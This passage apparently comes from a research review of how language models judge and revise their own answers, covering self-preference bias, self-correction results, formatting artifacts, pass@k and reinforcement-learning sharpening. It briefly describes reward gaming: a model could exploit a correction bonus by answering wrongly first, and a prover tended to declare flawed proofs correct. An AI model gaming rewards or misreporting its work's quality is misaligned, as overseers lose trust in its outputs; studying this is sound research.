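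More recent work suggests that what a judge is told about an answer's origin matters more than any ability to recognise its own style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style as a clue by having models make selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

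Where the work appears in a conversation can have a similar effect. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judged code and actions more leniently when these appeared in the model's own earlier turn than when a user presented them. Stating that the same model had produced them didn't cause this leniency, which conflicts with the effect of labels in the study by Chae and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks were so different. Like Tsui's experiments, the results in *Self-Attribution Bias* suggest that developers who want a model to check its own work should put that work in a user's message in a new conversation, where the model is more likely to use whatever ability it has to find the mistake.

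## When revising an answer helps and when it harms

Researchers use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model reviewing its own answer without outside information about whether it is right. In 2023, the evidence suggested that this usually did more harm than good.

### Early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On a sample of 200 grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues suspect that the request for a review pushed the model towards another plausible option. The size of the drop also depended on the wording of the review prompt. On the word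 problems, Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt, but only to 58.0% with another.

Earlier papers had reported gains, but Huang and colleagues attributed them to the design of the experiments. Some experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised a right answer. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the word problems. One method had left instructions out of the first prompt and supplied them only during the review. When Huang and colleagues put all the instructions in the first prompt, the initial score was 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1. Comparisons also ignored how many responses each method used. A debate between copies of a model used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

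A 2024 survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Self-correction worked when the model got reliable outside feedback or when developers had fine-tuned it on a lot of data. It also worked on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those with answers that split into parts the model can check separately.

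### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models do much of their revising before they give an answer. In the eight models that *First Try Matters* examined, reflection after the first answer raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, so on balance it no longer did harm. But it used 17% to 48% of all tokens, and the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Reflection seems more useful as training material. In the same study, two ordinary models were trained on chains of thought containing one to six candidate answers, with the total amount of text held constant. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on chains with six candidates than on chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later revision for only 0.3.

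An explicit request to revise can still help newer models if the answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several tasks, including SAT problems, which ask for true and false values that satisfy every condition. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong SAT answers and made none of its right ones wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it corrected 20% of its wrong answers and made 38% of its right ones wrong. Some of the SAT gain may come from having a second attempt, since Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with sampling another answer.

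Gemini Pro, the strongest model tested, gained less. On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, its accuracy rose from 34.2% to 35.4%. The net gain was small because 10.6% of all answers went from wrong to right, while 9.3% went from right to wrong.

### The balance between repairs and damage

A simple formula shows when revision pays. Suppose a model gets a share a of questions right at first. Some rule then decides which answers to revise, and it picks a share TPR of the wrong answers and a share FPR of the right ones. Revision turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability r (the repair rate) and a right answer into a wrong one with probability d (the damage rate). Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, write the net gain in accuracy as

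net gain = (1 − a) × TPR × r − a × FPR × d

A model that answers 1,000 questions with a = 0.8 starts with 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. If it revises all of them, with r = 0.3 and d = 0.1, it repairs 60 answers and damages 80, so accuracy falls by 2 points. If it revises only 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, at the same r and d, it repairs 36 and damages 8, so accuracy rises by 2.8 points.

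Hegde expresses the same condition in terms of precision, the share of the chosen answers that are actually wrong. Revision pays only if

precision > d / (r + d)

which is 25% in this example. Revising everything has a precision of 20%, because that is the share of wrong answers. The selective rule picks 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so its precision is 60%.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured repair and damage for 29 open models on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), word problems (GSM8K) and questions about cause and correlation (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, 20 of them on BoolQ. The table shows five combinations.

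| Model and task | Right at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |

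When revising, Llama 3.1 70B was more than six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. It still lost accuracy because it started with about eight right answers for every wrong one. The two reasoning models in the table corrected more of their mistakes and made few right answers wrong.

The wording of the request also affects how much harm revision does. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording did the least harm. More forceful instructions to switch answers led to more extra errors than extra corrections.

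The large gain for Llama 3.1 8B looks suspicious. A starting accuracy of 17.4% is very low for a model that corrected 65.2% of the errors Tsui planted in similar problems. Zhang counts an answer as wrong if the software can't find it in the model's text, and at least one of the other models was limited to 256 tokens per response. Some of Llama's apparent repairs may be answers that it failed to state the first time.

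### Answers that the software cannot read

Chen and colleagues studied this problem directly. If a model runs out of tokens before stating its answer, then states it during the revision, its score rises even though it never changed its mind. The reverse can happen too, if a model restates its reasoning at length during the revision and gets cut off. They therefore split the change in accuracy into three parts:

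total change = content effect + answers gained − answers lost

The content effect is the net gain on questions where the software could read both the original and the revised answer. "Answers gained" is the share of questions where revision replaced an unreadable answer with a right one, and "answers lost" is the share where it replaced a right answer with an unreadable one.

They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, with thinking switched off, and Gemma 4 12B. The 29 test combinations covered maths, code, general knowledge and multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the model had up to two chances to review its reasoning and fix any errors.

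The totals can be misleading, as problems with the prompts in the first round of experiments showed. The original prompts contained a placeholder that models sometimes copied instead of filling in, and they encouraged revisions so long that the software often cut them off. With these prompts, revision appeared to lower Qwen3.5-2B's score on MMLU exam questions by 5.3 points, but with better prompts it appeared to raise the score by 8.0 points. Most of this difference came from which answers the software could read, so we can learn little about the model's reasoning from either figure.

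The split alone can't prove that formatting caused the gains, because a model might change its mind at the same time as it fixes its format. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the text of both answers, added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and allowed the model to produce only valid letters, or only digits and number symbols for word problems. Every answer was then readable. They did this for 14 combinations and calculated how much of the gap between the total change and the content effect disappeared:

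share closed = 1 − |total with forced answers − content effect| / |original total − content effect|

The median was 71%. It covers only combinations where at least 8% of the first answers were unreadable, since the gap was small in the others. The paper's text counts eight of these, but its figures show six:

| Model and questions | Original total, in points | Content effect | Total with forced answers | Share closed |
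|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, CommonsenseQA | +7.0 | 0.0 | +2.5 | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TruthfulQA | +3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 75% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MMLU | +2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 | 85% |

Formatting explains most of the apparent gains, but gains of about 5 points remain for the two larger models on MMLU. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. The content effect may leave out real changes of answer on questions where the first answer was unreadable. Or the added phrase may help, since it prompts the model again instead of only reading off the answer it had already reached.

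In a related test with the original prompts, the researchers took Qwen3.5-4B's unreadable answers to word problems and added only a reminder to state the answer, "Therefore, my final answer is". The model then gave the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% after the full revision. But on two of the eight combinations with reliable results, the revision recovered clearly more than the reminder did, so revision sometimes does more than fix the format.

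Chen and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their study. They measured the content effect only on questions where both answers were readable, which depends partly on the revision itself. Repair and damage rates for these questions may differ from those for all questions. They also chose the limit for excluding combinations, 25% unreadable answers, after seeing the first results, and they didn't publicly register their plan in advance. The 29 combinations aren't a random sample of models and tasks.

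Their test of much larger models is weaker still. Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B appeared to gain 8 to 27.5 points from revision on five combinations, with a content effect of exactly zero each time. But 22% to 49% of their first answers were unreadable, and four of the five combinations would have failed the 25% limit. The researchers also relied on free access, and the provider withdrew Hy3 before they had finished. The missing answers mostly show that the setup suited these models badly, so the results are poor evidence about how large models revise when they have enough room to finish their answers.

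This formatting problem can affect other researchers' methods too. IoE is a published prompt instructing a model to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. It had improved GPT-3.5's accuracy on word problems, but when Chen and colleagues ran it on Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 85.5%. IoE requires the answer to be placed between two pairs of hash signs, which Qwen also uses for headings, and the software confused headings with answers. OpenAI has retired the version of GPT-3.5 used in the original test, so nobody can check whether formatting explains that gain.

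### Too little to gain, or no usable signal

To revise selectively, a model needs a signal that separates its wrong answers from its right ones, such as token probability or stated confidence. The calibration floor is the lowest AUROC at which selective revision can raise accuracy by at least one point. Chen and colleagues usually calculate it by assuming the signal follows two bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones.

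In the example above, with 80% accuracy, a repair rate of 0.3 and a damage rate of 0.1, the floor is an AUROC of about 0.68. If accuracy rises to 95% and the other rates stay the same, the floor rises to about 0.98. There are then 19 right answers for every wrong one, so even a few false alarms cancel out the repairs. A perfect signal would raise accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 6 points at 80% accuracy.

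A strong model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to correct. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2026) found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did.

Weak models have more mistakes to fix but have trouble identifying them. Chen and colleagues tested five confidence signals on the two smallest Qwen models, counting only questions with readable answers. None of the signals reached the floor on any of the three tasks. For Qwen3.5-0.8B on MMLU, the best signal had an AUROC of 0.517, which is barely better than guessing and below the floor of 0.779. Revising every answer had a negative content effect in five of the six model-task combinations.

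The larger models had better signals but rarely changed a readable answer. On the three tasks that both groups attempted, the typical share of changed answers was 0.5% for the two larger models (4 and 9 billion parameters) and 11.5% for the two smaller ones. Chen and colleagues don't present this as a general law about size because they compared only four models. Across all the combinations with larger models, choosing perfectly which answers to revise would have added at most about 3.6 points over the better of revising everything and revising nothing.

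Qwen3.5-9B on trivia questions was the only case with both a good enough signal for choosing which answers to revise and room to improve by revising them. Even there, a selection rule fixed in advance gained only 0.5 points on new questions, and it wasn't clearly better than choosing answers at random.

Better detection of wrong answers also can't help much if the model rarely repairs them. The old LLaMA-2-7B-chat model that Hegde studied repaired only 12.3% of the wrong answers it retried. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have raised the model's accuracy by about five points. Newer models can have this problem too. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports that four open models, including Phi-4, solved fewer than 40% of problems even when they had the location of the error.

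### Feedback from outside

Tests, tools and proof checkers make revision more likely to help because the model no longer has to judge its own answer. If a check never rejects a right answer, FPR and the damage term are both zero. In the example with 80% accuracy, a check that also caught every wrong answer would turn a 2-point loss into a 6-point gain.

Checks differ in how close they come to this ideal. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it is very reliable, though it doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended. Tests for a program cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass them. Even a check that catches a mistake may give little information about how to fix it.

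Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, examined program repair with Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote programs, ran them against tests and had five chances to repair each one using the error messages. Most of the programs that still failed ran without crashing but gave a wrong result. A crash usually points to a place near the fault, but a wrong result shows only that a fault exists.

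The experiment compared two ways to use six more calls to the model on these tasks. In the first, the model started again each time with no feedback. In the second, the model wrote a program and, when the program gave a wrong result, was shown it again with each variable's value written next to the line that produced it.

| Benchmark | Remaining tasks | Solved with fresh attempts | Solved with variable values |
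|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 |

The detailed feedback clearly helped on BigCodeBench, although the paper's abstract gives a success rate of 26.7%, somewhat lower than the 29.5% these counts imply. The advantage was largest for the 72-billion-parameter model, which solved 58 tasks with the values and 34 with fresh attempts. The models also resubmitted the same program less often, in 8% of attempts instead of 28%.

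On LiveCodeBench, the feedback didn't help. Fresh attempts did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. Some of the tests are hidden, and for those the feedback shows only that the program failed. But the feedback brought no real gain on the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that if a program uses the wrong algorithm, the values just show it running that algorithm correctly.

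Fresh attempts solved 227 BigCodeBench tasks that six calls with error messages had failed to solve, so feedback can keep a model working on a bad first program when it should start again. But the comparison covers only tasks where error messages had already failed, so it doesn't show how much ordinary test feedback helps in general.

### Training models to revise

Developers can also try to improve the repair and damage rates directly. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first tried fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of successful corrections. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, and the trained model got worse at correcting the different mistakes it now made. With ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts, the model learned to give the best first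 answer it could and then leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward in training as learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe avoids this in two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second attempt while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to what the original model would have written. In the second, both attempts earn rewards, and the second attempt gets a bonus:

bonus = α × (reward for the second attempt − reward for the first attempt)

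The model receives extra reward for correcting a wrong answer and an extra penalty for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. First attempts improved as well, although a model could in principle exploit this bonus by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. The table shows results on a set of competition maths problems, with the repair and damage rates calculated from the published shares.

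| Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt | Second attempt | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SCoRe | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

The model mostly learned to leave correct answers unchanged. By the net-gain formula, the lower damage rate alone would have turned the original 11.2-point loss into a gain of about 3.4 points. Revision also helped when Kumar and colleagues combined it with majority voting. With 32 solutions per problem in both cases, a vote over independent answers gained 7.4 points, and a vote over answers the model had revised once gained 10.5.

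Later work keeps the basic idea but changes the reward. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, gives a bonus whenever the second attempt scores higher than the first. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes S2R, a 2025 method that separates checking an answer from correcting it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach to individual steps, training the model first to prefer correct steps and only then to flag and replace wrong ones, because errors in judging and rewriting a step can compound if the model learns both at once.

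Proofs in ordinary language are a harder case, since there is often no final number to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model trained to write proofs tended to declare them correct even when a separate verifier model easily found flaws. It could improve its proofs when it received the verifier's criticism, so the weak point was judging its own work. They therefore rewarded the model for honest assessment as well as for good proofs:

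reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assessment × quality of its analysis)

The verifier scores each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model predicts that score. If the proof scores 0 and the model predicts 1, the reward is 0. If the model correctly predicts 0 and explains the flaws, the reward is up to 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The reward also depends on the quality of the explanation, because otherwise a model could be rewarded for correctly predicting a low score while describing flaws that aren't in the proof.

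After this training, the model's proofs of difficult olympiad problems improved substantially as the limit on attempts rose from one to eight. Those scores may be somewhat generous, because the model had been trained to satisfy the verifier that graded the proofs. Human experts gave the model's best proofs from a larger search 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a math competition for undergraduates. That search started with 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times, so the result reflects heavy sampling as well as better self-assessment.

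## Structural failures and limits of capability

SCoRe training made Gemini 1.5 Flash much less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The scores don't show whether the model gained an ability or started to use one it already had. Researchers often blur this difference when they call a failure "structural" or "fundamental".

"Structural" describes the cause of a failure, while "capability limit" describes whether the ability exists, so a failure can be both, either or neither.

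| Cause of the failure | The model has the ability | The model lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model's design or training | Unused ability: on a tracking task, Qwen3-14B recovers from 99.6% of errors in a user's message but only 9.6% of errors in its own reply | Depth bound: if TC0 and NC1 differ, no model with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through swap lists of every length in one forward pass |
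| Chance, in sampling or in what the training text happened to contain | Sampling slip: a model draws an unlikely wrong digit in a sum that it usually gets right | Missing fact: a model has never read what colour a certain kiosk in Madrid was on a certain day |

The missing fact fits its cell least well, because the model fails every time and the failure comes from its training text. But the omission is accidental, and the same network would have learned the fact if the text had included it.

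Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Sampling again helps when the model has made a slip, and looking up the answer helps when it lacks a fact. Writing out intermediate steps gets around the depth bound. If the model has an ability but doesn't use it, a different prompt may be all it needs.

### Three meanings of "structural"

Some researchers use "structural" for failures due to the architecture. The theorems about fixed-depth networks describe such limits, which hold whatever a network learns. Others use the word for failures due to training, which the same architecture could avoid if trained differently. For example, Shi's models couldn't combine newly learned facts with old ones after ordinary fine-tuning, but they could after training with a modified loss function.

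A failure can also be called "structural" because resampling, or having the model try again, doesn't fix it. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. This definition leaves the cause open. A model that lacks a fact will keep failing even if nothing is wrong with its architecture. Resampling can also produce a correct answer despite an architectural limit if the task has few possible answers. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, so a program that picked one at random would solve about 41% of swap problems with 64 tries at each.

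### Competence and performance

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that Noam Chomsky drew a similar distinction in 1965 between competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance, the use of that knowledge in practice. Firestone (2020) gives examples of failures of each kind in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Native English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses. They know the grammar but have limited memory and attention, whereas an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself.

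A fair test removes obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability in question. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer than at objects resting on a surface. Sometimes a fair test confirms the failure. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn grammar in sign language is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak.

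Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with an example from image recognition:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network label it a dog, though people notice nothing. When researchers designed changes to fool networks that saw through a simulated retina, the altered cats looked doglike to people too.
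- **Give people the machine's limits.** Some networks label patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who also had to pick from a list agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** As researchers cropped pictures more tightly, people's recognition failed abruptly and the networks' declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops using tests on people. With crops chosen for networks, the networks failed abruptly too.

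Obstacles in tests of language models include strict answer formats, short token limits and a ban on written steps. Whether an obstacle is unfair depends on the ability under test. A ban on written steps is unfair when testing whether a model can combine two facts at all, but necessary when testing latent reasoning.

A student who cheats performs well without competence, and a knowledgeable student may fail out of anxiety. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses these examples to illustrate the distinction between performance and competence. It argues that researchers use the distinction almost entirely to cast doubt on language models' successes, and seldom consider that a model might fail despite being competent. Research on unused abilities examines such failures.

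*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for a language model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and treats the model's answers to prompts as performance. This works poorly for reasoning, because a model may give the right answer a low probability straight after the question and a high one after writing out the steps. Both probabilities come from the same model, so the proposal needs a further rule for choosing between them.

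### Which failures a model can recover from

Islah and colleagues tried to classify failures by what fixes them. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on written reasoning, and trained another 1.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The models had to predict the output of short programs, solve grade-school word problems and answer graduate-level science questions. Each model normally had ten attempts at a problem. The main analysis covers 1,423 cases in which a model failed a problem at least once.

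The simplest repair was to try again. The other methods changed the token probabilities during a new attempt. One raised the temperature at a point that looked suspicious, spreading the probability more evenly across tokens. The rest mixed in scores from an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model from before this training, at a suspicious point, at a random point or at every token.

A case counted as repairable by intervention if it met two conditions:

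success rate of retrying ≤ 50%

success rate of the best intervention − success rate of retrying ≥ 5 percentage points

| Result | Share of the 1,423 cases |
|---|---|
| Retrying was enough | About 43% |
| An intervention clearly beat retrying | 37.1% |
| Nothing the researchers tried worked | About 20% |

To explain why retrying can fail where mixing succeeds, Islah and colleagues compare how each affects the order of the tokens. If two tokens have scores z₁ and z₂, then at temperature T

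p₁ / p₂ = e^((z₁ − z₂) / T)

Changing the temperature T changes the odds, but the token with the higher score is always more likely. If the wrong token scores 1.2 points higher than the right one, it is 7.4 times as likely at the experiment's normal temperature of 0.6, and still 2.2 times as likely at 1.5.

Mixing in the earlier checkpoint can reverse the order:

mixed score = 0.7 × (failed model's score) + 0.3 × (earlier checkpoint's score)

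If the earlier checkpoint prefers the right token by 4 points, the wrong token's lead becomes 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.36, so the right token is now ahead. In general, the order reverses if the weight on the failed model is less than

(right token's lead in the checkpoint) / (right token's lead in the checkpoint + wrong token's lead in the failed model)

which is 4 / 5.2 ≈ 0.77 here.

Sampling can pick a token other than the most likely one. If these two tokens were the only options, one attempt at the normal temperature would pick the right one about 12% of the time, and ten attempts would pick it at least once about 72% of the time. Retrying is useless only if the wrong token is so probable that the software excludes the right one. In the original attempts, the software sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, so a wrong token with more than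 95% would be picked every time.

An appendix to the paper shows how much the number of attempts matters. The researchers gave two of the models 64 retries per problem on the program task, at a slightly higher temperature. Retrying solved about 77% of the problems, 6 to 13 percentage points more than three attempts with the interventions. For one model, the researchers compared results by type of failure, and 64 retries did better on every type, including the one they had attributed to a locked-in wrong token. They accept that this explanation doesn't hold with so many retries. Retrying needed only about 1.5 times as much computation to match the interventions.

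Two other results also count against the explanation. The order of the tokens reversed in 93% to 99% of successful repairs and in 95% to 98% of unsuccessful ones (excluding one test with only six cases). Mixing at a random point also worked about as well as mixing at a suspicious one.

The 37.1% figure may also be too high, because it comes from comparing retrying with the best of four interventions. Suppose all five methods have a 20% chance of success and each gets three attempts. About 61% of cases would meet both conditions by luck alone. More attempts would shrink this effect, but the actual results show signs of it. Islah and colleagues wrote a rule that chooses an intervention from the token probabilities of the failed attempts. In the cases they had classed as repairable by intervention, the rule succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% for retrying and 26.6% for choosing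 an intervention at random. Across all 1,423 cases, the rule and retrying were almost tied, at 37.3% and 37.2%.

At least one of the failures was a formatting error rather than a reasoning error. The 4-billion-parameter model had to give the output of a program that copies a small table of values. It gave the right values but put the label "Return value:" in front of them, so the software marked the answer wrong. The intervention that repaired this case changed only the format of the answer.

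### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers also use repeated attempts to study what reinforcement learning does to a model. Their usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) started a dispute by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training often raised pass@1, the rate of solving a problem in one try, but the original models did as well or better when given many tries. In the paper's interpretation, training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, which is called sharpening.

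For example, suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 5% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B. Its pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 47.5%, but its pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%.

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper calls this result decisive, but the pass@64 percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

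Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, offer stronger evidence of sharpening, from models with 1.5 billion parameters. They took 29 word problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With 64 tries, the original model solved all 29. In another model, the features that training had strengthened most were mainly for arithmetic signs, breaks between steps and other formatting. Steering the untrained model along these features raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. These scores required answers in a set format, and accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored the format.

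Du and colleagues also found that longer training improved more than formatting. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers were scored regardless of format. They consider this a real gain in reasoning, though the model may again have become more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

Other studies have found that reinforcement learning also raises pass@k at large k. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model directly after pretraining. Its pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that a period of discovery comes before sharpening.

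The effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model's starting point. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it raised pass@32 when it began directly from a pretraining checkpoint. When models had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, it only sharpened what they could already do. The paper suggests that these models had little left to discover because they had already seen the solutions.

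*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary reinforcement learning might stop at sharpening. A model earns no reward on a problem it never solves, so it learns nothing from the problems that most need a new method. The paper argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can teach a model to solve problems that the original model could not.

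### When guessing looks like an ability

The case for sharpening assumes that solving a problem once in many tries shows an ability. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) object that guessing also succeeds eventually. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose test set had only 30 different answers. With 8,192 tries per problem, the model solved every one. Guessing at random among 30 answers would produce the right one at least once in 64 tries about 89% of the time. For the same reason, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k, the number of tries, between 2 and 32.

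Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. The table shows averages over five types of maths problem that differed from the training problems. GRPO and KL-Cov are reinforcement learning methods.

| Model | Right on at least 20% of tries | Right on at least 80% of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 1.1% |
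| After GRPO | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After KL-Cov | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The trained models solved far more problems reliably, which matters to anyone who wants a single answer but doesn't settle the dispute. Sharpening would also improve this measure, for example by raising a model's success rate on a problem from 5% to 85%. The measure reduces the effect of guessing, but it doesn't show whether the original model's occasional successes were guesses. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer is a more direct way to find out, and Dragoi and colleagues mention a version of pass@k that does this. Tasks such as proofs also help, because a lucky guess is very unlikely to produce a whole valid proof.

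The findings don't all conflict, because they come from different models, starting points and lengths of training. Sharpening explains the short runs on small models well. It doesn't explain why pass@1024 rose in the trillion-parameter model, unless the model was already solving those problems less than about once in a thousand tries, and a success rate that low hardly counts as an existing ability.

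### Objections to inferring an unused ability

If a model fails under one condition and succeeds under another, the second condition may have supplied the ability it lacked. The word "Wait" is a relatively safe hint because it is the same for every problem, but it may still signal that the model's last answer was wrong, which would give away the answer to a yes-or-no question.

The smallest of the fine-tuned models that Islah and colleagues studied solved 38% of 50 programming problems, while its earlier checkpoint solved 66% and the best mixture of the two solved 72%. The mixture's results may therefore show what fine-tuning had damaged rather than what the fine-tuned model could still do. Mixing in a different model worked about as well. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from a different generation, repaired 50.6% of 77 failures, compared with 50.0%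 for the earlier checkpoint. It is also unclear how much weight the earlier checkpoint had in the mixtures, because one table in the paper reverses the weights and gives it 70%.

Fine-tuning raises the same problem. Firestone describes image networks that identified objects by texture instead of shape, and so labelled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. After researchers trained the networks on pictures where texture didn't help identify the object, the networks used shape. Firestone concludes that they could have used shape all along but didn't need to, but the new training could equally have created the ability. Similarly, Tang and colleagues describe the early rise in pass@1024 as unlocking dormant abilities, but a newly learned method would produce the same rise.

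The training data can help separate these explanations. Tsui's fine-tuning examples contained very little maths, so they probably didn't teach the model new ways to solve maths problems. Training on worked solutions to difficult problems is much more likely to do so. The strongest evidence that a model already had an ability it wasn't using is that it succeeds with its original weights and a prompt that carries no information about the answer.

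Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder, because an experiment covers only the conditions researchers tried. The 20% of cases that Islah and colleagues couldn't repair came from small models and a few methods. More attempts, longer reasoning or a different prompt might have solved some of them.

A failure is more convincing evidence of a missing ability when researchers have ruled out other likely obstacles. Firestone's example is a test of whether two simple shapes are the same. The image networks of the time did well on many similar tasks, and people and machines chose between the same two answers. On one version, people learned the task from about six examples, while the best network did no better than chance after a million. Firestone still allows that another test might reveal the ability. A mathematical proof can rule that out, but only under its assumptions. For example, the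 theorems about fixed depth apply only to a single forward pass.
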